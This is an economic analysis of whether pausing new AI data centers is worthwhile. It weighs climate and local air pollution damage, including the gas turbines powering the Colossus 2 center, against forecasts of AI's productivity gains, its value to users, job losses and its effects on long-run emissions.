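If AI's annual benefit grows over time, the loss from a delay depends on whether AI later catches up to where it would have been without the delay. The table starts from a benefit of $100 billion a year.

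| What happens to the benefit | Present value without a delay | Lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same forever | $3.3 trillion | $99 billion |
| Grows 2% a year, and AI stays a year behind forever | $10 trillion | $296 billion |
| Grows 2% a year, and AI catches up when the delay ends | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

A pause on construction probably falls between the last two rows. Researchers would keep improving AI in the meantime, and a company that opened its data center late would fill it with newer chips.

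Delaying the 50-megawatt center by a year avoids only about 1 percent of its climate damage but loses about 3 percent of its net surplus. Delay alone is worthwhile only if the damage is more than three times the surplus, and a center that harmful should not open at all.

### What keeps running during a pause

A pause on new data centers leaves the existing ones running, so people would still get some of AI's benefits during the pause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems that anyone can download, calculates the loss from the difference between the rates of benefit during and after the wait. By that method, if existing centers could provide $90 billion of a $100 billion annual benefit, a year's pause would cost about $10 billion.

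Companies short of computing power would drop their least valuable work first. Suppose the surplus from an hour of computing falls in a straight line from $10 for the most valuable hour to nothing for the least valuable. Losing the bottom tenth of those hours would reduce the total surplus by only 1 percent. If AI computing would otherwise have grown by 50 percent in a year, as the electricity use of AI-focused data centers did in 2025, a year without growth would leave companies with a third less computing than planned and reduce the surplus by about 11 percent.

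The straight-line estimate probably understates the benefits lost in a pause. While chips are scarce, even the least valuable hour of computing in use is worth well more than it costs. Companies would also ration computing by price, so an advertiser might keep its access while a charity looking for a tuberculosis drug lost it.

Very little may be lost from a local pause, because when projects move elsewhere, their benefits move along with their emissions. Depp warned that projects would move and that inventions would come later, but fewer benefits are lost when more projects move.

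### When a delay could cost more

The loss could be much larger if AI speeds up the research that improves AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer whose computing power gains 5.5 percent in value every month, even after discounting. At that rate, an hour of computing a year from now is worth nearly twice as much as an hour today, and delaying a long expansion loses its most valuable part. Delay loses little in another case the model covers, where the capacity to serve customers grows over time regardless of what the developer does, because finishing early gives customers only what they can use at that date.

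Whether research can speed itself up like this is unsettled. Most inventions raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds whose effects last much longer: technologies that spread widely and prompt further inventions, and inventions that improve the process of inventing. AI could be both. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one model in which the tasks AI can't do hold back the whole economy, and another in which growth explodes despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

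*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, finds that faster research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even if AI takes over almost half of office and professional work. Physical tasks still slow research down. The model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound.

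### How much AI could add to output

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent over about ten years. A later forecast, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, put the boost to American growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces, by only 0.66 percent over a decade. The same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula and got 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs that the formula multiplies together.

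| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do, as a share of output | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ tenfold, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates an even larger gain, about 20 percent. It projects from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers that better models will raise productivity on affected tasks by 175 percent, then multiplies that by its other inputs. But the calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth automating. Including Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for that share reduces the gain to less than 5 percent.

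Acemoglu's estimate now looks low. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, though he still thought companies were slow to adopt them.

Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios for the United States in 2030 but don't say how likely each is. The last column of the table shows what the country would lose that year if the whole path were delayed by a year, calculated from their growth rates. The dollar amounts assume an economy of $31 trillion, about today's size.

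| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Total factor productivity compared with no AI | GDP growth in 2030 | Lost in 2030 to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% of GDP, $0.1 trillion |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +3.1% | 5.4% | 3.3% of GDP, $1.0 trillion |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +13.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% of GDP, $3.9 trillion |

A pause on new buildings would cause only part of that loss. GDP also overstates the benefit, because some of the extra output comes from extra machines, and people gave up other things to pay for them. Total factor productivity is closer to net surplus, and its gain is less than half the GDP gain in every scenario.

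The extreme scenario has few supporters among economists. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that people will keep spending money on things AI can't yet make, and that those things will limit growth. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still be enormous. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in standard medium-run forecasts.

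Little of AI's effect on productivity has appeared in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the effect has been small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large effects are likely later. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads the revised figures of early 2026 as the first signs of AI's gains. The data by industry fit the Fed paper better. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national change.

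### More code than software

AI can raise activity far more than it raises results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

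People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those steps much less. If a team spends half its time writing code and half checking it, a tool that writes code instantly can at most double the team's output. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, so it may miss some of the gains.

Growth in AI use or electricity consumption is weak evidence of growth in benefits, so it is a poor guide to what a pause would forgo. Where human checking is the bottleneck, another year of new data centers adds little, but the same data centers could be worth far more if AI learns to do the checking too.

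### What users would want in return for giving it up

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so GDP misses much of what they gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. AI vendors' consumer revenue was about $14 billion worldwide.

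The median user wanted about $11 to give up AI. If everyone valued AI that much, the total would be $16 billion. Much of the gap between the median and the $124.50 average comes from the 12 percent who refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the average. Some of them rely on AI for their work and would refuse much more, but others may have refused casually, since no money changed hands. The survey also leaves out what businesses gain.

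A pause wouldn't take away the tools people already have, so the yearly increase in AI's value is a better guide to the cost of a pause than the total value. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to Americans at $183 billion a year in July 2026. If it had stayed at its level of a year earlier, Americans would have been $67 billion a year worse off. The loss from a pause would probably have been smaller, because some of the increase came from new users, and existing data centers could have served some of them. Average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although the models kept improving.

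### Injuries and illness

AI can also prevent injuries and deaths, a benefit that measures of economic output capture poorly. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Crashes injure about 2.4 million people a year on American roads. If driverless cars took over 1 percent of the driving and prevented 80 percent of the injuries from that driving, each year's delay would mean about 19,000 more people hurt. But the computers in the car do the driving, and data centers train the software, so a pause on new data centers would probably slow the taxis less than local permits and the supply of cars do.

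In medicine, the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from its use in reading scans. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous. Software like this needs little computing power, so a pause would hardly delay it.

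New drugs may depend more on large data centers. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a treatment that halved the toll would save about 300,000 lives by arriving a year sooner. At Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes, the 350 million tonnes of emissions that the IEA projects for all data centers in 2035 would cause about 79,000 deaths. So even a halt that prevented all of those emissions would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented if it had more than about a one in four chance of delaying such a treatment by a year. That chance is probably much lower, because drugs spend years in clinical trials that extra computing does little to shorten.

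### Subtracting the harm AI does

AI also harms people in ways unrelated to the climate, such as fraud, addiction and lost jobs. The forgone benefit is what remains after subtracting these harms from AI's benefits.

Job losses are the easiest to quantify. In the extreme scenario, office and professional employment falls by more than a fifth by 2030, and national unemployment reaches 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent, which puts about 14 million more people out of work. The gain in total factor productivity would be worth about $4.2 trillion a year, so unemployment alone would cancel it only if a year without a job cost each of those people about $300,000.

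The distribution of the gain can more easily turn it into a loss. In that scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. For someone who gives little weight to extra income for shareholders, the gain is small and is outweighed by the harm to the millions of people who lost their jobs, so a slowdown is worthwhile even if it avoids no carbon. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the losses of office and professional workers and leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. No country has made a transfer that large in response to new technology. If AI spreads widely but makes work only a little cheaper, compensating workers could use up most of the gain.

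A pause may only postpone the job losses. In the model, unemployment rises because offices lay off workers faster than other employers hire them. Slower adoption would help, but a year's halt followed by rapid adoption would bring the same layoffs a year later.

For people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, lowering that risk could outweigh everything else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development during a period of very fast progress. In its model, a month's pause at the start of that period raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a factor of about 1.12. After about 16 months, another month's pause does more harm than good, because dangerous systems are already running and waiting prolongs exposure to them. A pause on construction is also a clumsy way to reduce the risk, since developers could keep training new models in their existing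 data centers.

### Why spending is not the loss

Opponents of restrictions often cite the investment at stake. For example, *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by a technology industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that chip tariffs would cancel, delay or move abroad $450 billion of data center spending by 2030. It counts each dollar of that spending as a dollar of lost GDP, on the reasoning that a dollar spent creates 65 cents of value in the United States, which grows to 1.7 times that amount as the money is spent again.

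That multiplier makes sense when workers and factories are idle. When they are busy, they can move from AI to other projects, and the country loses only the difference in value. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, also measures how much the country is spending on AI, which is a poor guide to what it will get in return.

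In *Winning the AI Race*, Guo and Seshadri (2026) oppose a moratorium in Wisconsin but don't count all the lost investment as its cost. The state has $9.6 billion of data center projects pending or paused. They estimate that if a two-year moratorium permanently drove away half of that investment, Wisconsin would forgo between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion of value added over ten years, or 4 to 25 percent of the lost investment. Value added still includes wages that many of the workers could earn elsewhere. The estimate leaves out what users in other states would lose if nobody built the centers anywhere.

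Revenue can also be too low a measure, as the chatbot survey shows, because users may gain much more than they pay.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

National statistics should soon rule out some of the scenarios. Those that Korinek and colleagues describe diverge almost entirely after 2027, and by 2030 American growth would be about 2.4 percent in one and 15 percent in another. But growth figures will reflect the effect of AI as a whole, while a pause removes only the part that depends on new data centers.

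We could learn more about that part from the price of computing. If companies still pay high rents for old chips in 2028, even the least valuable uses will be worth a good deal, and blocking a new center would give up a lot. Falling rents would suggest that the last centers built add little. AI companies could help by publishing how they divide their chips between research and customers, and which work they drop when they run short.

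Instead of offering people money to give up AI altogether, researchers could learn more by actually paying them to use last year's models for a month. The sum people demanded would be close to what a year's delay costs them. For local economies, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* already compares about 1,500 data centers with 52 that companies announced and then canceled. Researchers could similarly follow the customers of canceled projects to learn whether they found computing elsewhere, paid more for it or did without.

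## A worked comparison for American data centers

Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the output of the industry that runs American data centers was worth about twenty times more than the damage from the centers' pollution. That comparison uses national totals. For a single new data center the result can be much closer, and it depends mainly on the cost of a tonne of carbon and the center's value to its users and owner.

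### How Muller counts the damage

Muller's 2,800 data centers come from a commercial database of those operating in the third quarter of 2025. It lists the power that each center's computers draw and the overhead, meaning the total power the center needs for each unit that reaches the computers. He assumed that the centers use 55 percent of their capacity on average, which gives each one's yearly electricity use:

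computers' power × overhead × 8,760 hours × 0.55

A data center with 50 megawatts of computers and an overhead of 1.3 would use about 0.313 TWh. All American data centers together used 251 TWh, between 5 and 6 percent of the country's electricity.

To turn electricity into emissions, Muller multiplied each center's use by the average emissions of its grid region. He then estimated how the emissions affect the air that people breathe, using a computer model called AP4. Sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other gases from power plants form fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. AP4 estimates how much they raise the level of particles in each county, and then the number of extra deaths:

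extra deaths = people × yearly risk of dying × (1 − e^(−β × added particles))

β measures how strongly particles raise the risk of death, and Muller takes its value from a long-running study of American adults. If the particles raise the risk by one part in 10,000 in a county where 10,000 people die each year, the model adds one death.

Muller values each death at about $10 million. This figure, the value of a statistical life, comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller uses the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

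With greenhouse gases valued at the EPA's $190 a tonne, the damage comes to $24.6 billion a year, including $4.6 billion from local air pollution. If each early death is valued at $10 million, the $4.6 billion corresponds to at most about 460 early deaths a year. Many occur in large cities such as Houston, Chicago and Pittsburgh, because the particles travel far and more people breathe them there.

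Muller changes one assumption at a time and gets a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Pricing carbon at $50 a tonne produces the low end, and running the centers at 75 percent of capacity produces the high end. A stronger link between particles and deaths gives $31 billion. But several assumptions could be wrong at once. The higher running rate and the stronger link together would give about $42 billion. A carbon price of $1,000 a tonne would alone raise the original estimate to $110 billion.

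### Why North Dakota stands out

Muller's state figures show why the damage exceeds the industry's output by so much in North Dakota.

| Place | Electricity used (TWh) | Damage per MWh | Industry output per MWh | Damage ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 46.4 | $92 | $301 | 0.31 |
| Ohio | 13.5 | $129 | $416 | 0.31 |
| Iowa | 9.5 | $152 | $201 | 0.76 |
| Wyoming | 2.2 | $113 | $53 | 2.1 |
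| North Dakota | 6.5 | $102 | $19 | 5.5 |
| United States | 251 | $98 | $2,170 | 0.05 |

Power for North Dakota's data centers does about as much damage per megawatt-hour as power for the average American center. The state stands out because its recorded output per megawatt-hour is less than 1 percent of the national figure. This is probably because much of the value its servers produce appears in other states' accounts. The industry pays North Dakotans only $44 million a year in earnings while causing $665 million of damage, but most of that damage is climate harm, which falls mainly outside the state.

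The damage per megawatt-hour is a better guide to where new centers should go. Among the ten states whose data centers do the most damage, it ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa. In six of the ten it exceeds the average commercial price of electricity. In Virginia the damage is $92 and the price is $95, so charging a company for the damage would nearly double its power bill.

### AI's part of the total

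Muller assigns 15 percent of the electricity to AI, which amounts to 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of damage. If AI raised American GDP by 0.5 percent, or about $155 billion, the damage would be 2.4 percent of the gain. If it raised GDP by only 0.1 percent, the damage would be 12 percent of the gain. The damage would equal the gain if AI raised GDP by about 0.01 percent.

The 15 percent share comes from a 2025 review and is probably too low now. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that the electricity use of AI servers would grow 30 percent a year, but consumption at AI-focused centers rose 50 percent in 2025. A study this year by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), summarized by Energy Central, puts AI's share at 15 to 25 percent. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. If the chips drew 71 percent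 of that on average, they would use almost 190 TWh a year, close to 40 percent of what the world's data centers used in 2025. This figure is probably too high, because many of the chips were new and not all were running.

The total has grown as well. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate from equipment sales that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, and that their use would grow 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026. That brings it to about 300 TWh this year. Their figures leave out cryptocurrency mines, which account for 51 of Muller's 251 TWh and do no AI work. (The mines cause 21 percent of the damage in Muller's table, slightly less than the quarter given in his text.)

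If AI uses a third of the 300 TWh, it uses about 100 TWh. That is consistent with the rough figure in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) of a few percent of American electricity. For 2030, Smith and colleagues expect a total of 649 TWh (range 521 to 843), with AI servers using 55 percent of it. That would be about 357 TWh, excluding cooling. The table applies Muller's damage rates to all three amounts and divides the results by today's GDP of about $31 trillion.

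| AI's electricity use | At $50 a tonne | At $190 | At $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 TWh (Muller, 2025) | $1.5 billion, 0.005% of GDP | $3.7 billion, 0.01% | $16 billion, 0.05% |
| 100 TWh (2026) | $3.9 billion, 0.01% | $9.8 billion, 0.03% | $44 billion, 0.14% |
| 357 TWh (2030) | $14 billion, 0.05% | $35 billion, 0.11% | $156 billion, 0.50% |

Each percentage in the table is the break-even rise in GDP. Muller compares the damage from AI's electricity use in 2025 with gains that forecasters expect by 2030, when AI will use far more power. Using the 2030 figure for electricity raises the damage at $190 a tonne from 2.4 percent to 23 percent of a 0.5 percent rise in GDP. At $1,000 a tonne, the damage cancels the whole rise. Even so, every break-even value is below the 0.66 percent productivity gain that Acemoglu, one of the most cautious forecasters, expected over a decade.

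### What the national sum leaves out

Muller uses average emission rates, but the emissions from new demand depend on marginal rates. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use marginal rates for 13 regions, which range from 0.41 to 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Muller's average works out to 0.42. Their marginal damage from local air pollution ranges from $4 to $17 per megawatt-hour, however, which is below Muller's $18 in every region. With values from the middle of both ranges, the national damage would be about $29 billion, a sixth more than Muller's estimate. The choice between average and marginal rates matters much more for a single project than for the national total.

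Muller's average is higher than the 0.31 tonnes that the Harvard team calculated for 403 large centers. Part of the gap may come from the smaller centers and cryptocurrency mines that he includes. But researchers disagree even about the large centers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) finds that 90 percent of their demand is on grids with above-average carbon emissions, while the Harvard team found their electricity slightly cleaner than average.

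Using GDP to measure the benefit is a more serious weakness, because it overstates net surplus. If only two fifths of the rise in GDP is surplus, roughly as in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, this year's break-even value at $190 a tonne rises from 0.03 percent to 0.08 percent.

GDP also leaves out much of what users gain. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts that gain far above the $9.8 billion of damage. Even the $16 billion implied by the median user's answer exceeds the damage at $190 a tonne, but it falls short of the $44 billion of damage at $1,000 a tonne.

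So the totals favor AI unless carbon is very expensive and AI is worth much less than most economists think.

### One new gigawatt on gas

Suppose a company wants to open a center with one gigawatt of AI servers and run it on gas. Building it would cost about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In its model of yearly costs, Epoch AI assumes that such a center draws 71 percent of its servers' full power on average and needs 14 percent more for cooling and other equipment. The center would use about 7 TWh a year. An efficient gas plant emits 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating that electricity would emit about 2.8 million tonnes a year.

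Epoch AI estimates that the center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the cost of construction and equipment spread over their useful lives.

| Cost of a tonne | Yearly climate damage | Compared with the center's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.14 billion | 2% |
| $190 | $0.53 billion | 6% |
| $1,000 | $2.8 billion | 33% |

Blocking the center is worthwhile only if its net surplus is smaller than the climate damage it causes. At $190 a tonne, the center does more good than harm if its services are worth at least 7 percent more than they cost to provide, or a third more at $1,000 a tonne.

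The $0.53 billion is a little less than the center would pay for its electricity at the average industrial price. Some developers already accept a bigger extra cost to get power sooner. On-site gas, which the IEA estimates at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, would cost this center about $0.8 billion a year more than grid power at the average industrial price. A carbon tax of $190 a tonne would therefore probably not stop many developers.

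The cost of the chips matters more than the climate damage. Epoch AI's estimate of the center's yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. That $6 billion difference is eleven times the climate damage at $190 a tonne. Even a regulator who knew the exact cost of carbon couldn't tell whether the center was worth building without knowing how long the chips would stay useful and how much people would pay for the computing they provide.

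Suppose developers propose 100 such centers, with net surpluses spread evenly from nothing to $4 billion a year. If each tonne of emissions does $50 of damage, three or four of the centers would do more harm than good. At $190 a tonne it would be 13, and at $1,000 it would be 70. Blocking all 100 at $190 would avoid $53 billion of damage a year but give up $200 billion of surplus. Blocking them all would be better than allowing them all only if a tonne did more than about $710 of damage. A tax set at any of these prices would stop only the harmful centers, provided that owners captured the full surplus.

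### What the turbines do to the neighbors

Gas plants also pollute the local air. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the turbines that power Colossus 2, another of Elon Musk's data centers near Memphis. The turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026. Mississippi let them operate without an ordinary air permit because they were temporary.

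Satellite measurements showed that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50 percent higher in the spring and early summer of 2026 than in the same months of 2024 and 2025. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Three quarters are Black, and two thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators did not approve the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometers away.

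Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Only 18 percent of those deaths occur in Mississippi. The emission rates imply that the turbines produce about 5 TWh a year, so the health damage is roughly $9.50 per megawatt-hour, within the range that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use. A data center that used 7 TWh a year from similar turbines would cause about $70 million of health damage a year, an eighth of its climate damage at $190 a tonne. Using a more recent estimate of how deadly the particles are would nearly double the number of deaths, and the study doesn't count harm from ozone, childhood asthma or the soot that the turbines emit directly.

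Almost all of this harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. If every turbine had it, the damage from a 7 TWh center would fall to about $7 million. Over 30 years, the damage avoided by fitting the system to new turbines is worth about one and a half times its cost. When a turbine stays at a site only briefly, the system costs more than the damage it avoids there, so Qiang and colleagues recommend standards that still apply when the equipment moves to another site.

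### Clean power instead of a ban

A third choice is to build the center with clean power. If new clean power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than gas, or $125 for each tonne of emissions avoided, the center's power would cost $0.35 billion more a year, about 4 percent of the center's annual cost. The switch is worthwhile if each tonne does $190 or $1,000 of damage, but not if it does $50, because the switch would then cost $0.35 billion to avoid $0.14 billion of damage.

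The option of requiring clean power greatly weakens the case for a ban when carbon is expensive. At $1,000 a tonne, banning a gas-powered center is better than allowing it if its surplus is below $2.8 billion, but banning a center on clean power is better only if its surplus is below $0.35 billion. A higher carbon cost strengthens the reason to require clean power but not the reason to ban a center that has it. If the only clean power available costs $115 more per megawatt-hour, as off-grid solar does at the Colorado site, the clean-power threshold rises to about $0.8 billion.

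Clean power may also arrive later than gas. If it takes two years longer, burning gas in the meantime would emit 5.6 million tonnes, causing $1.1 billion of damage at $190 a tonne. Waiting would avoid that damage but postpone the services. If the center produces a surplus of $1 billion a year, burning gas and then switching is better at $190 a tonne, while waiting is better at $1,000. Because of lock-in, burning gas first makes sense only if the permit requires the switch.

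### Which inputs change the answer

The next table starts from a gas-powered center with a net surplus of $1 billion a year, about 12 percent of its yearly cost, and changes one input at a time. The surplus is hypothetical because no company publishes this figure.

| Change | Yearly damage | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|
| None: efficient gas plant, $190 a tonne | $0.53 billion | Yes |
| A tonne costs $50 | $0.14 billion | Yes |
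| A tonne costs $1,000 | $2.8 billion | Not on gas |
| Coal supplies the power | $1.2 billion | No |
| Less efficient gas turbines | $0.73 billion | Yes |
| 2.3% of the gas leaks before use | $0.67 billion | Yes |
| Turbines have no pollution controls | $0.60 billion | Yes |
| Chips last seven years (surplus $2.5 billion) | $0.53 billion | Yes |
| Chips last three years (loss of $3.5 billion) | $0.53 billion | No, even without pollution |

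The less efficient turbines convert about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity and emit 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Nearly half of the gas equipment that developers propose for data centers is of simpler, less efficient kinds, according to figures that Qiang and colleagues cite.

The 2.3 percent leakage rate comes from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a leak of that size adds about a quarter to the climate damage from gas over 100 years. In their paper, including leaks raises the combined figure for gas by less than 1 percent, apparently because of a mistake with the percentage.

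None of the three problems with gas changes the answer alone, but they often occur together. Simple turbines without controls, burning gas from a leaky supply, would do about $0.98 billion of damage a year and cancel almost the whole surplus. A state that allows on-site gas can therefore do a lot of good by regulating the turbines, even if it never decides what a tonne of carbon costs.

When a ban moves computing to another site, the effect on the comparison depends on how that site is powered. If half of the blocked center's work moves to a site with the same kind of gas power, the ban avoids half the damage and gives up half the surplus, so the comparison comes out the same. If that half runs on coal instead, it emits about 3.3 million tonnes a year, more than the 2.8 million the original center would have caused, so the ban gives up half the surplus and increases global emissions.

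## Whether AI raises or lowers emissions over the long run

AI affects emissions through the ways people use it as well as through the electricity data centers consume. People may use it to save fuel or to produce and consume more, and either effect could exceed the data centers' own emissions. If AI cuts emissions overall, slowing its deployment would harm the climate. But AI could also speed up an economy that still runs mostly on fossil fuels, in which case it would add more emissions than the data centers alone produce.

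### The savings AI could bring

Software that controls heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10 percent, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. Better routes and driving can save 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's fuel, and other tools find methane leaks or improve the fuel mix in cement kilns. The agency estimates that existing tools could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they spread widely through factories, buildings and transport. That is four times what it expects data centers to emit. But it is only about 5 percent of energy-related emissions, which the IEA calls far less than is needed to address climate change, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

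Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, expect larger savings from just three sectors: power, meat and dairy, and cars. They assume a new technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. AI can speed this up by making the technology cheaper, more appealing or easier to get. For example, it might design a plant protein with a better texture, so that people eat less beef. The savings would total 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) compares savings of this kind with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions from AI.

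The two estimates of savings differ partly because the IEA counts tools that save energy today, while Stern and colleagues also count changes in what people buy and eat. Those changes are harder to attribute to AI. Solar panels and electric cars are spreading anyway, and nobody can observe how fast they would have spread without AI. Similarly, Stern and colleagues say that lowering British thermostats by one degree would avoid 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year. But people can do that by hand, so AI should be credited only with the savings from people who wouldn't have done it otherwise.

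Over several decades, AI could cut emissions more by helping to invent new technologies than by improving existing ones such as thermostats. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero emissions by 2050 must come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA reports that AI at one American laboratory predicted the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations, and that one candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 percent. A much cheaper battery would cut emissions for decades. But a promising material can still fail in testing or manufacturing, which take years and don't speed up much with more computing.

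### How much has happened so far

Little of this has happened at scale. The IEA sees no momentum toward the wide adoption its estimate assumes, and warns that the savings could be marginal even in 2035. Most successes in its 2026 study were still individual projects. One platform, for example, manages heating and cooling in 250,000 European buildings and can reduce demand by 2 gigawatts when the grid is under stress. This helps prevent blackouts, but much of the demand may only move to another hour.

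Most of the obstacles to deploying AI-based climate solutions are unrelated to AI itself. Only about 43 percent of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, and energy companies say their biggest problem is a lack of digital skills. Many utilities also earn a fixed return on the equipment they buy, so a utility that uses software to avoid building a power line gives up profit. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow deployment with the 50 percent rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centers in 2025.

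Some of the best-known claims about savings have little evidence behind them. Companies and journalists often repeat that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10 percent, a figure from a report by Google and the consultancy BCG. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that it rests on BCG's experience with its clients, with no detailed calculation. A group of environmental organizations reviewed 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26 percent cited a published academic paper and 36 percent cited no evidence, according to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*. The groups call the 74 percent without an academic paper "unproven". That is too strong, since a factory's own meter readings can be good evidence. But the groups also found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

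Chatbots and video generators drive most of the growth in data centers, while the tools that save energy are usually much smaller. Many commercial systems for buildings and grids use older machine-learning methods. The IEA says that specialized models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general models. A pause on centers above 50 megawatts would therefore delay few of the savings the IEA estimates, and those savings are a weak reason to approve any particular large center.

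Methods developed for language models now improve predictions about new materials, and scientists increasingly use large language models in their work. If these models begin to do much of the research on batteries or reactors, the largest emissions reductions will come to depend on large data centers.

### Cheaper driving and cheaper oil

Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car needs per mile by 10 percent. Each mile is cheaper, so people drive more. If they drive 3 percent more, the saving shrinks to about 7 percent, and if they drive 11 percent more, it disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect, and it usually cancels only part of the saving from ordinary improvements in fuel economy.

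Driverless cars could cause a larger rebound because they save the driver's time as well as fuel. A commuter who can sleep or work on the way may accept a much longer trip, and the car may drive home empty. The IEA warns that a shift from public transport to driverless cars could negate AI's other emissions savings. Neither the IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes nor the total from Stern and colleagues is reduced to account for rebound.

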